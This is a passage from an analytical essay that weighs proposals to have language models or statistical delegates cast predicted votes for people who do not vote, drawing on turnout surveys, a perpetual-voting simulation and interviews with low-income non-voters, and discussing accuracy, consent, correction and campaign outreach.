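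These differences are larger when several elections are counted together. According to Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, 48% of White citizens who were old enough to vote in the 2020, 2022 and 2024 national elections voted in all three, compared with 27% of Black and 25% of Hispanic citizens. About a quarter of all citizens old enough to vote in the three elections voted in none of them.

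Disadvantage doesn't always reduce turnout, though. Women voted at a higher rate than men in 2024 (66.9% to 63.7%, according to the Census Bureau), so this argument doesn't justify adding predicted votes for women as a group.

### Do outcomes follow the people who vote?

If everyone had voted in the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump would still have beaten Kamala Harris, by 48% to 45%, according to KETR's *Trump still would have won in 2024* (2025). His actual lead was 1.5 points. Pew asked nonvoters whom they would have chosen, and 44% said Trump and 40% said Harris.

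In Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of those who stayed home* (2025), Caroline Soler and Brian Schaffner reached a similar result with a different survey. They also found that full turnout probably would not have changed the winner of any Senate race. But the non-voters they surveyed preferred Democratic House candidates by 2 points, while Democrats lost the actual House vote by about 3.

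Missing votes may have mattered more in other years. *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, a study of House elections from 2016 to 2020, found that people for whom voting seems burdensome tend to favour Democrats. Differences between states' voting rules were large enough to decide which party won the House majority in some years.

Unequal turnout could also affect what politicians do after they win. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of whether policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely than those of everyone else. Overall, the studies suggest that it does, but the results vary considerably.

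Some studies disagree. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* reports that Wlezien and Soroka found no link between wealth and influence, and that two other studies suggest the poor are better represented than the rich. Elkjær and Iversen found that redistribution policies match middle-class preferences better than those of the poor or the rich.

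Another criticism is that policy can match the preferences of the rich without the rich having extra influence. Suppose a country has equal numbers of rich, middle-income and poor people, and a tax cut is supported by 65% of the rich, 60% of the middle-income group and 35% of the poor. Overall, 53% want it. A government that counted everyone equally would cut the tax, as most rich people want, even though most poor people don't want it.

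Even if the rich have extra influence, turnout may not be the main reason. Donations, lobbying and the backgrounds of politicians could produce the same pattern. The review found about as much inequality, on average, in European countries as in the United States. It did not compare countries by how unequal their turnout was, so it can't show how much policy would change if everyone voted.

The claim that outcomes favor voters therefore seems plausible but uncertain. A supporter of stand-ins could reply that influence matters even when it doesn't change the result. By the standard of due influence, a group that makes up 20% of citizens but only 12% of voters has too little influence, even in a landslide. That reply is reasonable, but it supports stand-ins only if their votes express what the group wants.

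### Checking a vote that nobody cast

Because non-voters have no reported vote, researchers have to check their emulated votes against substitutes, all of them imperfect.

One approach is to ask non-voters after the election which candidate they preferred, as Pew did. This gives a total for the group, but surveys disagree on it. For 2020, Pew found that non-voters preferred Joe Biden by 11 points, while the survey that Soler and Schaffner used put his lead at 5. Many non-voters also have no clear preference to predict. In 2016, 37% named Hillary Clinton, 30% named Donald Trump, and the remaining third named neither.

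Researchers can also hide the votes of voters who resemble likely abstainers, as Majumdar and colleagues did in Aarau. But these voters may differ from actual abstainers in ways that a profile misses.

Another option is to wait until non-voters vote in a later election and compare the model's predictions with their choices. Pew's surveys show why this can mislead. Eligible people who skipped the 2020 election preferred Biden at the time by 46% to 35%, but those of them who voted in 2024 chose Trump by 54% to 42%. Either many people changed their minds or those who voted in 2024 were not typical of the group. A model that had correctly predicted a Biden lead for this group in 2020 would look wrong if checked against the 2024 votes.

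The best test would be to choose non-voters at random, persuade nearly all of them to fill in a ballot, and compare their ballots with the model's predictions. It would also be the most expensive, because non-voters are the people election officials and pollsters find hardest to reach.

Models seem likely to make large errors when standing in for non-voters. Soler and Schaffner report that about 80% of non-voters have no college degree, and models tend to be less accurate for less educated people. Gudiño-Rosero found this accuracy gap in all six models in the Brazilian experiment, even after training them on equal numbers of people with and without a college education.

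Non-voters' preferences have also changed quickly. In 2012, non-voters without a degree preferred Barack Obama by 20 points, and in 2024 they preferred Trump by 7. A model that had learned the old pattern would have predicted the wrong candidate for many of them in 2024. Party affiliation is also an unreliable guide. In 2024, 48% of non-voters identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, but only 40% said they would have voted for Harris.

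The smallest models may not produce a party preference for nonvoters. In the Czech study by Neruda and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano usually gave no preference for people it had rated certain not to vote, while the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave one for everyone. Asking about party choice separately from turnout might produce the missing preferences, but it would not show whether they were accurate.

Any test should also include a simpler method, which assumes that non-voters would choose the same way as voters of similar age, education and other characteristics. Political scientists have used this approach for years. If a language model can't do better, there is little reason to prefer it, because the simpler method is easier to inspect.

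### Artificial delegates in a series of votes

The most direct evidence on whether an artificial delegate's errors do less harm than a voter's absence is a simulation in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025). It models groups that make many decisions in a row, such as committees, where a minority that keeps losing should eventually get its way.

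Each simulation had 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority group, who made 50 decisions. In each decision, they chose among five options with five features, such as cost or feasibility. A simulated voter gave every feature a weight and approved an option if

Σ (weight × feature score) + random noise > the voter's threshold

For example, a voter might give cost a weight of 0.7 and speed a weight of 0.3, with an approval threshold of 0.5. An option that scores 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on speed gets a weighted total of 0.62, so the voter approves it. An option that scores 0.3 on cost and 0.9 on speed gets 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the voter doesn't approve it.

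An artificial delegate estimates one voter's weights and threshold from that voter's earlier approvals, and votes only when the voter is absent. The delegates use logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, rather than language models, and they do not use demographic profiles.

The researchers compared four rules. Approval voting chooses the option with the most approvals each time. The other three take account of earlier decisions:

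- Perpetual Phragmén makes the supporters of each winner share a burden, as in the method described in the previous section.
- Perpetual Consensus gives everyone one unit of voting weight per round and makes the winner's supporters pay back 20 units between them. If ten people supported the winner, each gains 1 and pays 2.
- Perpetual Quota favours options whose supporters have won less often than their numbers would justify.

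They measured fairness in three ways. The longest dry spell is the largest number of consecutive decisions a voter went without a win. The Gini coefficient of influence is 0 if everyone has had the same influence and approaches 1 if one person has had it all. A win counts for less influence when more people approved the winning option. Quota compliance is how often voters had about as many wins as their support justified. For example, if six of 20 voters agree on an option in each of ten rounds, and nobody else approves it, their quota is three wins.

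Absences can give people too little or too much influence under these rules. People who miss a vote have no say in it, but under Perpetual Consensus they keep gaining weight while away and lose none for wins, so they have too much influence when they return.

With Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, absences made dry spells longer and influence less equal. With Perpetual Phragmén, dry spells also grew longer, but influence became more equal. When delegates replaced the absent voters, both measures returned close to their full-turnout levels. They were slightly worse on average, but the differences were generally not statistically significant. Once voters were absent more than half the time, the delegates had too few real votes to learn from, and fairness declined.

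The results for the third measure, quota compliance, are less encouraging. Absences had little effect on it, so the delegates had little to restore. Under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, compliance was slightly lower with delegates than at full turnout.

These results support the claim that using a good stand-in can be better than leaving a vote uncast, but the test favoured the delegates. Their design assumed that voters weigh features in the way described above, and the simulated voters did exactly that. The voters' preferences also never changed.

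The study also leaves out the central problem of unequal turnout. Shah and colleagues made absence equally likely in both groups, but in reality poorer people are absent more often. If the minority had been absent more often, its delegates would have had fewer votes to learn from and would probably have made more mistakes. The researchers also did not report whether the delegates' errors differed between the majority and the minority.

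A delegate would have no past votes to learn from if its owner never votes. A quarter of Americans voted in none of the three elections Pew studied, and the share was 41% among Hispanic citizens and 20% among White citizens. Ballots are secret, so even for frequent voters, a delegate could learn only from the choices they agreed to share. For everyone else, it would have to rely on a profile, which led to the group errors described in the earlier sections.

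### When a stand-in is worse than an absence

In a two-candidate election, leaving a group out has the same effect on the lead as counting it as evenly split, because either way it adds nothing to either candidate's lead. Let p be the share of the absent people who would really choose candidate A, and q the share that a model predicts. The stand-ins then distort the lead more than the absence did if

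|q − p| > |p − 50%|

In other words, the prediction has to be closer to the truth than an even split would be.

| Real support for A among absent people | Predictions that do less harm than absence |
|---|---|
| 52% | between 50% and 54% |
| 57% | between 50% and 64% |
| 70% | between 50% and 90% |
| 90% | anything above 50% |

A model that is right more than half the time can fail this test only if its errors are systematic, because purely random errors pull its estimate of the group's support towards 50% but never past it.

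Using a model's estimates for non-voters could easily be worse than leaving them out. Among 2024 non-voters who named one of the two main candidates, about 52% chose Trump, so a model's estimate would have needed to be within 2 or 3 points of that share to be an improvement. For 2020, when about 57% chose Biden, it would have needed to be within 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by almost 11 points for the least educated voters in 2020, and an error that large for non-voters would have done more harm than leaving them out.

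Stand-ins have more room for error when a group's members mostly want the same thing, so the case for using them is stronger for a cohesive minority. But they have to be tested on each group separately. Suppose 1,000 people do not vote. Of these, 800 would support A by 75% to 25%, and the other 200 belong to a minority that would oppose A by 80% to 20%. A model that misses the difference predicts 75% support for A in both groups.

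| | A's lead among the 800 | A's lead among the 200 | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences | 400 | −120 | 280 |
| Nobody votes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted votes | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Using stand-ins reduces the error in the vote total from 280 votes to 220, but it leaves the minority worse off than if nobody had voted on its behalf, because the minority's own stand-ins helped the candidate it opposed.

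Under simple approval voting, even perfect stand-ins can leave a minority worse off. Shah and colleagues found that the minority in their study sometimes benefited from absences, because it could win when many majority members were away. If ten of the 14 majority members were absent but only one of the six minority members was, the minority would win by five votes to four. If every absent member had a stand-in, the majority would win every decision. Under majority rule, filling in missing votes helps the absent members of a minority only if there are enough of them to change the outcome.

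Low turnout also has the advantage of being visible. If turnout in a poor district is 30%, everyone can see that most of its residents did not vote. If a model fills in votes for the other 70%, the official record shows full participation, and the model's mistakes about the residents look like their own choices.

### Barriers and refusals

Whether it is acceptable to vote on behalf of nonvoters depends partly on why they didn't vote. Some people miss the chance because they are ill, can't leave work or lose their registration to an error. Others abstain because they find both candidates unacceptable, and a stand-in would overrule that choice.

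Barriers to voting contribute to unequal turnout. The Brennan Center attributes much, but not all, of the growing racial gap in turnout to restrictive state laws passed after a 2013 Supreme Court decision weakened federal protections.

Interviews suggest that few poorer non-voters abstain because of practical problems. For *The Political Disconnect* (2026), Laurison, Diaz and colleagues interviewed 232 low-income and working-class people in Pennsylvania, 144 of whom voted rarely or never. Only 12 of the 144 said practical problems, such as polling hours or registration, had kept them from voting, while 83 said voting would be easy or had been easy in the past. The sample was not random, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere.

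Most of these people had views on public issues, but 85% said at some point that politics is for people unlike themselves. A Black single mother in Philadelphia, whom the researchers call Lala, last voted for Obama. She stopped voting because her life had not changed, though she did not rule out voting again. A model would almost certainly predict a Democratic vote from her profile. Even if that prediction matched her preference, casting the vote for her could still be wrong, because she no longer wanted to support any candidate.

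She chose not to vote because she felt that politicians ignored people like her, so her case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Low turnout can also be a response to the choices available. The Loop's *Can policy choice reduce the income gap in voting?* describes a study of 102 elections in 30 democracies, which found that more low-income people vote when parties offer a wider range of economic policies. A stand-in has to choose among the options these people rejected.

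However, 42% of non-voters wished they had voted, while 57% had no regrets, according to Pew figures that Governing published in December 2024. A fair system would have to treat these two groups differently, but it can't distinguish them using a demographic profile.

### Consent and correction

Shah and colleagues reject the view that people who don't vote have accepted whatever the others decide, because many had no real opportunity to vote. That seems right, but by the same reasoning, their silence is not consent to having a model vote for them, even if it predicts their votes correctly.

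People could be asked in advance whether they want a stand-in, but opt-in and opt-out systems both have drawbacks. If citizens have to sign up, probably only those who already follow politics will do so, and the turnout gap could reappear as a gap in sign-ups. If everyone gets a stand-in unless they object, the system reaches more people but presumes the consent of those who trust politics least.

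One compromise would be to ask everyone who registers to vote or renews an identity document whether they want a stand-in. The choices could include a stand-in for all elections, only when illness or work prevents voting, or never. People who didn't answer would not get a stand-in. This would respect deliberate abstention, but it would miss many people who have little contact with public offices.

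Consent given once is not enough, because opinions change. People would also need to be able to correct or dismiss the stand-in, see what information about them produced the predicted vote, and leave the ballot blank. Lazar and Manuali argue that procedures for settling conflicts should be simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They doubt that language models can meet these conditions, but accept that an agent could avoid relying on outdated preferences by asking its owner again.

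Giving people a right to correct the model that stands in for them would also help to check its accuracy, but it could widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a model gets 15% of votes wrong in a well-educated group and 25% in a poorer one. If half of the first group's errors are corrected but only a tenth of the second's, the error rates fall to 7.5% and 22.5%, and the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 15.

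Secrecy is another difficulty. A system that shows people their own predicted votes has to link each vote to a name, which creates a list of everyone's likely politics. Keeping each person's stand-in on their phone would reduce this risk, but people without phones would need another arrangement, and some of them are voters the system is meant to help.

Someone who reviews the predicted ballot, corrects any mistakes and approves it has in effect voted, so most of the objections about consent disappear. The objections remain for people who never look at the ballot, who probably include most of the people the argument from unequal turnout is about.

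### Would campaigns stop looking for voters?

Stand-ins might also weaken efforts to get people to vote. If stand-ins already represent poor citizens who don't vote, parties, charities and governments have less reason to knock on their doors, remove barriers or open polling stations nearby. Those citizens might also feel less need to vote.

Campaigns already neglect people who do not vote, partly because they rely on prediction. Scholars Strategy Network's *Strengthening Political Engagement Among Working-Class and Low-Income Communities* explains that campaigns use statistical models that work best for people who have voted before, and often skip non-voters to save time and money. An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that records of who voted in the past have helped widen the gap in how much contact rich and poor people have with campaigns.

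A supporter of stand-ins could reply that there is therefore little outreach to lose. Stand-ins might even increase outreach, because a party that now ignores non-voters could lose an election over their predicted votes. But the party would have a reason to influence the predictions, and it might win more of those votes by studying how the model responds to a profile than by visiting a poor neighbourhood and listening to people there.

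The people Laurison and colleagues interviewed wanted politicians to listen to them and wanted to see changes in their own communities. They rarely asked for easier ways to vote. A language model standing in for them would not make politicians listen to them, and it could help bring about changes in their communities only if politicians responded to predicted votes as they do to real ones.

Language models that stand in for non-voters could help raise turnout if officials sent people a predicted ballot before the election and invited them to correct it or vote in person. Nobody seems to have tried this, but a city could test it by sending such ballots to a random half of its regular non-voters and comparing how many from each half then voted.
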